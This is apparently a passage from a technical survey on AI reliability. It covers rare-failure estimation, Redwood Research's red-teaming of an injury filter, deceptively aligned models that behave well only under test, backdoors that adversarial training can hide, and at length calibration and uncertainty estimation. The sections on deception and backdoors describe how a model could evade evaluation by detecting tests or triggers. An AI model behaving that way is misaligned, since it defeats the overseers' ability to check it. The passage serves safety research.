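Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times more likely to come from it than from the original model. Among 500 samples, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The original model's estimated failure rate is therefore 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. In the paper's tests, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

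The estimates also changed greatly with small changes in wording. The estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for a paraphrase with the same meaning. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the topic as a whole. Estimates for many wordings are more useful. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrases, Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case among the rest fairly accurately.

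Their method requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into its results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need the unsafe version. They regularly shift effort towards the partial answers that look most likely to end in the rare failure.

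Forecasting reduces the number of tests needed but still assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, so forecasts for billions of queries would extrapolate well beyond what they checked.

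### Redwood Research's injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried adversarial training on a small stand-in for the catastrophe problem, which Christiano had suggested. A language model added a sentence to a story, and a separate classifier had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character. An injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe.

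The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, made from fan fiction and machine-written continuations. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Hired workers wrote examples that they believed contained an injury but that the classifier gave less than a 5% chance of containing one. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the handwritten attacks. The researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted, which added 12,514.
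3. Workers rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. This added 4,904.

Other workers judged that only 46% of the handwritten examples contained an injury. The researchers had chosen injuries because non-experts could recognise them fairly easily, so the low figure suggests that even a simple kind of catastrophe has many disputed cases.

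For the final tests, the researchers set the filter to block any continuation that scored above about 0.2%, a very cautious threshold. The filter rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless continuations, but this hardly affected story quality because the generator could try again. Human raters preferred the filtered continuation to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

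Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time that workers needed to find a failure:

| Workers' method | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary data. A fresh test set of about 100,000 examples contained 2,447 injuries. The original classifier missed 2 of them, and the classifiers from the three successive rounds of adversarial training missed 3, 2 and 2. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have reliably detected even a halving of the rate.

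The failures that workers found after adversarial training tended to be less blatant. One researcher rated ten attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst attack on the original classifier involved a character who had lost a hand. The worst on the final classifier was about a dead woman who meets her father in the afterlife, which implies that he has died too. But workers had not found all the blatant failures. After publication, a member of the team used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to let it through.

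The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive. It had hoped for a filter in which no one could find a failure, and had fallen well short. The researchers suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot signs of the workers' attacks, with little gain in robustness elsewhere. They blamed their instruction to push the score as low as possible, which encouraged borderline injuries and left the classifier few blatant ones to train on. They also blamed updating the classifier only once during the last round, which let workers reuse the same tricks. They thought a better-run project might have had a different result, so they did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work.

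The task also poorly represented the catastrophes that most concerned the researchers. A small classifier could miss an injury because it misunderstood the story, and a larger one would probably do so less often. Hacking into a data centre, by contrast, takes skill, so models become more capable of it as they improve.

### Models that behave well only when tested

A capable model with a harmful aim might behave well whenever it detects a test and pursue the aim only in deployment. Researchers call such a model *deceptively aligned*. The 3/n bound does not apply to such a model, because it holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment.

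Hubinger discusses an extreme example from Christiano in which a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. Nobody has found the factors of this very large number. The model can check for them by multiplying, but the adversary cannot create such an input without finding them first. If someone eventually publishes the factors, the model will encounter them in deployment and misbehave. The date would be a simpler trigger, since it often distinguishes training data from later use.

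*Relaxed adversarial training*, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, lets the adversary describe a situation without producing it. A description α might be "the input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates

risk ≈ max over α of P(α occurs in use) × P(the model misbehaves, given α)

and training penalises the model for a high result. If the overseer puts the chance of the factors appearing at 1% and the chance of misbehaviour in that case at 90%, the risk is 0.9%, although nobody can write the input. The probability that α occurs also stops the adversary from winning with far-fetched descriptions.

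Estimating the chance of misbehaviour is the hard part, because the overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can write. It has to infer from the model's internal structure what the model would do. Hubinger's proposal therefore depends on interpretability tools that a deceptive model cannot fool. His overseer is also a strengthened version of the model itself, so a misaligned model could corrupt its own oversight.

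The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to calculate such probabilities without finding a failing input. The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs, approximates how each layer of the network transforms it, and then estimates the probability that a catastrophe detector would be triggered. For example, if the detector responds only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is independently active on 1% of inputs, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. If the features always occurred together, the probability would be 1%, so the result depends heavily on the independence assumption.

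In principle, this could expose a deceptive model that almost never mistakes a test for real use. Its rare mistakes would give it a higher probability of catastrophe than a harmless model, even if no red team found them. When the Alignment Research Center published the proposal, it had not beaten importance sampling and did not yet know how to build a suitable catastrophe detector. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related calculation that can outperform ordinary sampling, but only on networks with random weights and simple input distributions. For trained language models, the paper uses adaptive sampling of their activations.

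Latent adversarial training is a form of relaxed adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's internal state. *Latent Adversarial Training* presents the idea with two models, an Agent and a Surgeon. While the Agent processes an input, the Surgeon alters its activations to make it misbehave, and the Agent then trains to behave well despite the alteration. The embedding attacks in the previous section are similar but alter only the numbers that enter the first layer. If some pattern of activations represents "this is not a test", the Surgeon might be able to create that pattern directly, without an input that would produce it.

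Some alignment researchers doubt that this makes the search easier, because the Surgeon still has to discover which activations to change. The Surgeon may also create internal states that no real input could produce, and training against those could use up some of the model's capacity without making it safer.

Researchers can study concealment by planting a *backdoor*, a rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a chosen trigger. In some of these experiments, ordinary adversarial training hid the behaviour instead of removing it. The models learned to tell the real trigger from the red team's imitations and still misbehaved on the real one. In later experiments, latent adversarial training weakened some planted backdoors without using the trigger. The researchers could check this by testing the trigger they had chosen, but a developer who suspects a model of concealing something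 would not know which input to try.

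## What an uncertainty estimate means and how it is made

Developers can only train a model to avoid the failures they find. Uncertainty estimates can help with the ones they miss, but only if the estimates are accurate. Researchers can measure this accuracy in several ways on test data from the training distribution.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

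P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of all the answers a model gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. This requirement covers only the model's top answer. A stricter one covers every class. If a model gives "wolf" a 30% probability on many pictures, 30% of those pictures should show wolves, even where "dog" was the top answer.

Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

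ECE = Σ (nᵦ/n) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 600 at 95% confidence and 400 at 60%. It gets 510 of the first group right (85%) and 240 of the second (60%), so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%. A *reliability diagram*, which plots accuracy against confidence, would also show the direction of the error, which here is overconfidence in the 95% predictions only.

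The ECE can miss errors that cancel. If half the predictions in a bin have 81% confidence and are right 89% of the time, and the other half have 89% confidence and are right 81% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so it adds nothing to the ECE. The same can happen when a model is overconfident at one hospital and underconfident at another.

Chance pushes the estimate the other way. In a bin of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about three percentage points, and this difference adds to the ECE. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that ECE estimates can be strongly biased and that many variants exist. They used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so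 figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

ECE may also add little information beyond accuracy. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests models that handle both pictures and text, found a rank correlation of −0.96 between ECE and accuracy, so it relies mainly on calibration plots.

### Scoring rules and ranking

A calibrated model can be useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a model gives every patient a risk of 10%, the base rate. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its predictions don't help a doctor tell who is ill. A second model gives 100 of the patients a risk of 82%, and 82 of them are ill. It gives the other 900 a risk of 2%, and 18 of them are ill. This model's ECE is also zero, but its high-risk group includes most of the sick patients.

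*Scoring rules* can tell these models apart because they grade each forecast against what happened. If q is the forecast probability of an event, two common rules are

log score: −ln q if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

Brier score: (1 − q)² if the event happens, q² if it doesn't

Lower is better for both scores. The base-rate model has an average Brier score of 0.09, and the other model has 0.032. Their log scores are 0.33 and 0.14.

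Both rules are *strictly proper*. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, define a proper loss as one whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability, and a strictly proper loss as one for which no other report does as well. For the Brier score, if the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

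The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. The remaining term, p(1 − p), comes from the event's unpredictability, which no forecaster can avoid.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. One example is to score a forecast by its distance from the outcome. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30. A model trained to minimize this score would learn to make overconfident forecasts.

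The log score penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.1% to an event that then happens gets a log score of 6.9. The log score has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score for a single event never exceeds 1.

Users who only want to know which answers to check first need good *ranking*, meaning that right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure ranking with the area under the curve (AUC), which the sepsis studies also used. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example of 1,000 predictions, the AUC is 0.66. If the developer relabels every 95% as 85%, the ECE falls from 6% to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.66. A model that gave every answer 75%, its overall accuracy, would also have an ECE of zero, but its AUC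 would be 0.5, no better than chance.

### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

Most classifiers already produce a confidence score. The last layer of the network gives each class a number called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 into exponentials of 54.6, 2.7 and 1, then divides each by their sum, so the top class gets 54.6/58.3, or 94%. Using this probability as the uncertainty estimate takes no extra computation, but it assumes that training has made the probabilities match how often the predictions are correct.

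There is some reason to expect a classifier's probabilities to be calibrated. Classifiers usually train on the log score, also called cross-entropy loss. Minderer and colleagues note that, because this is a proper scoring rule, a model that minimized it on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. But real training sets are finite, and a network can fit them too closely.

A 2005 study reported that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were often poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, while LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, was less accurate but had an ECE of 4.9%. Across the datasets and networks they tried, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. In the cases they plotted, the error nearly always came from overconfidence.

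Guo and colleagues suggested that networks become overconfident because, once they classify almost every training image correctly, they can still lower their training loss by raising their confidence, for example from 99% to 99.9%. Larger networks have more capacity to do this. On new images, they also become more confident in their wrong answers, which worsens their log score. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log score on test images got worse. Greater depth and width, less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training) were all associated with worse calibration, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes.

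*Temperature scaling* corrects a model's confidence by dividing every logit by one number, T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 94% to 74%. A T below 1 raises confidence. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The developer chooses the T that gives the best average log score on labelled examples set aside for this purpose, which takes a fraction of a second.

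The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling, and for two alternatives from the same study. *Histogram binning* replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on the set-aside examples. *Matrix scaling* recombines all the logits with a learned matrix.

| Dataset and network | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 25.5% |
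| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.9% | 2.0% | 6.5% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% | Did not converge |
| Reuters news articles, small text network | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Matrix scaling failed even though it includes temperature scaling as a special case. With 100 classes, it had to learn about 10,000 numbers from only 5,000 set-aside CIFAR-100 images. When the researchers gave each class its own scaling factor, the factors came out nearly equal, which suggests that these networks were overconfident by about the same factor for every class.

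Temperature scaling requires set-aside labelled examples, and it assumes that the inputs the model receives in use come from the same distribution as those examples. A single temperature T also can't correct a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

### Newer image models

Large networks are not always overconfident. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families on ImageNet. Some of the most accurate families were also among the best calibrated, notably the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated, but the balance between accuracy and calibration differed between families, and changing a model's size didn't give it another family's balance. The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the differences either. When one ResNet-based model was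 pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three more recent image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were instead underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%, while a vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the vision transformer's to 2.1%, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was a uniform lack of confidence that was easy to correct. Isotonic regression and splines, which are more flexible corrections, did even better on ImageNet.

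These results did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained several of the models on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional designs, ConvNeXt and the much older ResNet, were better calibrated than the transformers on all four. Temperature scaling worked about as well on skin images as on ImageNet. On the other three, it helped less and the more flexible methods lost their advantage. Hekler and colleagues did not identify what makes newer models underconfident. Architecture, training data and training technique had all changed at once.

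The confidence of a model that combines vision and language can be far above or far below its accuracy. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about pictures with an average confidence of 99.9% and was right 55.6% of the time. On another dataset, the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M was right 92.2% of the time at confidences mostly between 37% and 63%. Both had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 40%. According to the paper, Qwen's figure may partly reflect how the researchers computed confidence, which was from the probabilities of the few tokens in a short answer.

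The same doubt applies to CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy. But *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the probabilities from CLIP's raw similarity scores as nearly uniform, which makes them badly underconfident until they are sharpened with a small temperature. The two findings are probably compatible, because CLIP's confidence depends on how its similarity scores are converted into probabilities. Developers therefore have to measure calibration on the exact system they will deploy, using data like their own.

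### Deep ensembles

Softmax confidence comes from a single network, and a different training run might have produced a network that gave another answer. A *deep ensemble* uses this variation by training several networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point, then running all of them on every input and averaging their probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods. The method trains each network with a proper scoring rule, and the paper also tried adversarial training to make the probabilities change more smoothly around each example.

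An ensemble's averaged forecast never has a worse log score than the average of its members' scores. Suppose two networks give the right class probabilities of 90% and 30%. Their log scores are 0.11 and 1.20 (lower is better), with an average of 0.65. The averaged forecast is 60%, which scores 0.51. The ensemble does better because moving from 30% to 60% improves the log score more than moving from 90% to 60% worsens it.

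Averaging also lowers confidence where the members disagree, since the top probability of the average can't exceed the average of the members' top probabilities. This helps overconfident networks. For networks that are already underconfident, such as ConvNeXt, it could worsen calibration unless accuracy rises enough to make up for it, and the developer may need to fit a temperature afterwards.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. A *shallow ensemble* avoids most of the extra computation by sharing every layer except the last among its members. Both kinds of ensemble assume that the members' predictions will differ on inputs the training data covers poorly. But members trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and the ensemble is then as confident in it as they are.

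### Dropout and other approximations to Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, the developer keeps every setting θ of the weights under consideration, and weights each by how plausible it is after seeing the data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here p(θ | D), the *posterior*, is proportional to the probability of the data under θ times the probability of θ before seeing the data. Settings that fit the training data well count for more. The prediction for an input is uncertain when many good settings give different predictions for it. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods draw a limited number of settings and average their predictions.

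*Monte Carlo dropout* gets its settings from a common training technique. During training with dropout, the software switches off a random share of the network's activations at each step. Developers normally stop doing this once training ends. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on:

1. Run the input through the network with a random 20%, say, of the activations switched off.
2. Record the class probabilities.
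3. Repeat with a new random selection each time.
4. Average the probabilities, and treat their spread as a sign of uncertainty.

With Monte Carlo dropout, the developer trains only one network but runs it once per sample for each answer, dropping units at random each time. The method assumes that the resulting networks resemble a sample from the posterior. The spread of their predictions depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses, so it doesn't measure only the uncertainty left by the data.

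The *Laplace approximation* starts from a trained network and treats its weights as the centre of a normal distribution. The curvature of the loss determines the distribution's width. If changing a weight barely affects the loss, the data barely constrain its value, and the distribution is wide in that direction. Developers often apply the method only to the last layer, which takes little compute. The method assumes that all plausible weights lie near those found by training. A related method, SWAG, fits a normal distribution to weights saved at intervals during training.

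### How the methods compare

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented 19 methods and tested 18 of them on ImageNet, all with a ResNet-50 network. Most methods had an AUC within 0.014 of the plain network's softmax confidence for ranking right answers above wrong ones. The main exceptions were two *evidential* methods, which train a network to output a distribution over possible probabilities. They ranked answers better but were less accurate, and they lost their advantage when compared with other methods at similar accuracy.

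The methods came out in a different order on calibration. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation had ranked answers no better than the plain network, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were much lower. Both use labelled validation examples, which most of the other methods don't.

| Method | Extra cost | What it assumes | Compared with softmax on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
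| Softmax confidence | None | Training produced honest probabilities | – |
| Temperature scaling | Labelled validation examples | One correction suits all inputs | Much better calibrated, same ranking |
| Laplace approximation | Validation examples and a curvature calculation | Plausible weights lie near the trained ones | Much better calibrated, same ranking |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Several runs per answer | Thinned networks resemble the posterior | Similar ranking |
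| Deep ensemble | Several networks to train and run | Networks disagree where they lack knowledge | Similar ranking |

On this evidence, a developer who expects only ordinary inputs should start with temperature scaling and needs a good reason to use a more demanding method. But the comparison may understate how well ensembles perform. Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks, which could leave the ensemble members more alike than networks trained from scratch. Results on small datasets are also a poor guide to results on large ones. On nine of the 13 tasks, the methods' ranking on CIFAR-10 had a rank correlation of at most 0.5 with their ranking on ImageNet.

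### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Ensembles and Bayesian methods produce several predictions for each input, and researchers hope to learn from them why a model is uncertain. *Aleatoric uncertainty* remains however much data of the same kind the developer collects. If a blurred X-ray is ambiguous, for example, training on more X-rays like it won't help, and the doctor should order another test. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data could reduce. If the model was trained on too few cases of a disease, collecting more of them should help.

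The usual way to separate the two relies on *entropy*, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

A 50/50 forecast has an entropy of one bit, and a certain forecast has an entropy of zero. For an ensemble of N members with predictions p₁ to p_N, the total uncertainty is the entropy of their average prediction, and it splits into two parts:

aleatoric = average of H(pᵢ)

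epistemic = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of H(pᵢ)

Consider two networks that classify a picture as a cat or a dog. If both give each class 50%, their average prediction is also 50/50, and the total uncertainty is one bit. Each network's own entropy is also one bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one network gives the cat 100% and the other gives the dog 100%, the average and the total are the same as before, but each network's own entropy is zero, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. If one network gives the cat 90% and the other gives it 10%, the total is still one bit, of which 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic.

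A single softmax output that matched the average would be 50/50 in all three cases, so the split adds information. It is still standard practice, according to *probly* (2026), but it may not measure the quantities its labels name.

### Whether the two can be separated

Two networks may both predict 50/50 because the picture is ambiguous, or because neither has learned anything about cats and dogs. The formula counts the uncertainty as aleatoric in both cases, although more data would remove it in the second. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) makes this objection, arguing that the epistemic term measures divergence rather than ignorance. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that the term only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off when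 data is limited.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what counts as data. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's exact physical state could predict a toss better than chance, even though the toss looks random. *JUCAL* (2026) describes how, in practice, measuring an additional feature of each case can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

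Uncertainty can also come entirely from ignorance and still not shrink with more training data. Suppose a hidden switch determines the right answer for some input, and data of the kind the model will meet in use never shows the switch's position. Looking at the switch would remove the uncertainty, but no amount of further training data would. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that such cases exist. It concludes that epistemic uncertainty can't be defined both by the entropy formula and as the part that vanishes with more training data.

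Alamri and colleagues think much of this argument is unnecessary, because each measure follows from a choice of loss. Their derivation gives the entropy formula for log loss and variances for squared error. If two networks forecast tomorrow's temperature as 10 and 14 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the epistemic part is the variance of the two forecasts, which is 4, and the aleatoric part is 1. People should use these variances if they care about squared error, and entropies if they care about log loss. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise start from the decision a person has to make and the loss from getting it wrong.

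This derivation has a third term, *bias*, which is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. If every network in an ensemble assigns 99% probability to the same wrong answer, the epistemic part is zero and the aleatoric part is only 0.08 bits, but the bias is large. A developer can calculate the epistemic and aleatoric parts from the networks alone but needs the right answer to calculate the bias, so an ensemble can't detect errors that all its members share. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reaches a related result, that the spread of a model's predictions cannot encode bias if that spread is calibrated, though it argues that such models remain trustworthy locally.

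In experiments, the two parts of an uncertainty estimate rise and fall together. Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet for the 12 methods that allow the split. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in ImageNet, which leaves the networks fewer examples to learn from. But the researchers estimate the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less, so most of the correlation comes from the method.

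Part of the cause is arithmetic. Suppose four of five networks give a 100% probability that a picture shows a cat, and the fifth gives 95%. The total uncertainty is 0.081 bits. The formula assigns 0.057 of this to aleatoric uncertainty and 0.024 to epistemic, although the only sign of uncertainty is that one network differs from the rest. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show that when an ensemble is very confident, the aleatoric part must be the larger one. For an ensemble of N networks, the two parts constrain each other whenever the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits, which is 0.2 for five networks. They proved the exact constraint for two classes, but for more classes it rests on a conjecture that their simulations support.

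Larger networks are more confident, so they reach this limit more often. As Christensen and colleagues increased their networks from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Some of that fall may be genuine, because the larger networks were also more accurate. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) suggests that the share may also fall because a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Averages vary less than their parts, so several large networks would make similar predictions even where training data is scarce. Kirsch recovered some of the lost epistemic uncertainty by splitting large models into diverse smaller ones. In Christensen and colleagues' experiments, adding members to an ensemble also raised the epistemic share, but required more computation.

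How well aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated also depends on the method. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) found that ensembles separated the two best overall, while Flipout, an approximate Bayesian method, gave an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

Measuring epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with separate tools looks more promising than splitting a single uncertainty estimate into the two. Mucsányi and colleagues paired a plain network's confidence with a measure of how far an input lies from the training data, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model with a separate estimator for each kind. The epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors, and the aleatoric estimate tracked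 disagreement among human labellers, but only on datasets that recorded such disagreement.

Both results depend on using human disagreement to measure aleatoric uncertainty. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) objects that this disagreement is not guaranteed to match the true randomness in the labels. People may disagree about a picture because it is ambiguous, or because some of them don't know the difference between two breeds of dog.

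## Uncertainty on unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Temperature scaling did well in the previous section's comparison, which used ordinary ImageNet pictures. Safety depends more on unusual inputs, where models make more mistakes and developers rarely have labelled examples for correcting the confidence scores.

### Calibration under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. The researchers applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets at five strengths each, producing 80 altered versions of each set. The correct labels stayed the same, so they could still measure calibration. The table gives the median expected calibration error (ECE) across these versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

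| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout on the last layer only | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

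Every method got worse as the corruption grew stronger. Temperature scaling matched the others on mild corruption but did worse than them as the corruption increased, because the developer sets the temperature using clean images and doesn't adjust it when accuracy drops. An ensemble's confidence, however, falls when its members disagree, as they tend to on heavily blurred photographs.

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as a single network, so Ovadia and colleagues checked whether size explained its advantage. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong shift. An ensemble of five gave most of the benefit.

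Ensembles did not always do best. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of values for every weight, was the best method on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, but it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits and was hard to get working on larger problems. The researchers also trained a model on 37 million examples to predict ad clicks, then replaced some of its input categories with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%, and the ensemble's 10.0% was no better than a single network's. The ensemble still had the best Brier score at most levels of shift.

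Even the best method, the ensemble, could be badly overconfident. In one test, classifiers trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria were also given sequences from 60 other classes. Fewer than 65% of the ensemble's answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Large pretrained models

Newer image models can become better calibrated as their inputs get worse. Hekler and colleagues found ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA underconfident on ordinary pictures, and also tested them on corrupted ones. Corruption lowered accuracy more than confidence, as it does in older models, but in the newer models this offset some of the initial underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the expected calibration error of the three newer models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

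Two errors happen to cancel here, and recalibration can undo that. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence on clean images, so nothing offsets the effect of corruption. At the two highest levels of corruption, it made EVA's ECE 1.8 and 3.4 points worse than with no correction.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied more realistic shifts, including new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places, using 420 models trained on eight tasks. Classifiers that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and a further test indicated that this was due to the pretraining rather than to model size.

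For a single model, the most effective correction was to add unrelated pictures to the calibration set. These were photographs of textures, even for mammograms and tissue slides, and equaled about 10% of the set. Plain temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a method designed for distribution shift. The textures probably help by raising the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse.

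Combining three models improved calibration further. The textures often did harm in these ensembles, and calibrating each model before averaging worked better under distribution shift than calibrating the average. Ensembles of pretrained models gave the best results.

The kind of pretraining may also affect calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares models pretrained on satellite data with general image models. The satellite models were no more accurate on corrupted images, and their ECE was higher in all 15 combinations of corruption and strength, always because of overconfidence. The paper cautions that other differences between the models could explain this.

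Confidence corrections for language models also transfer imperfectly. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), separate models trained to predict whether an answer is right improved calibration on familiar tasks, but the gain did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that its main method reduced calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language changed. A variant that relied on the model's token probabilities did well on familiar data but was worse than no correction on new mathematics problems. In *CALIBER* (2026), training on mathematics improved calibration on science and trivia questions, though clear errors remained.

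### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-distribution detection* tries to recognise that an input is unlike the training data, whatever answer the model gives. A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The score can come from one of three places:

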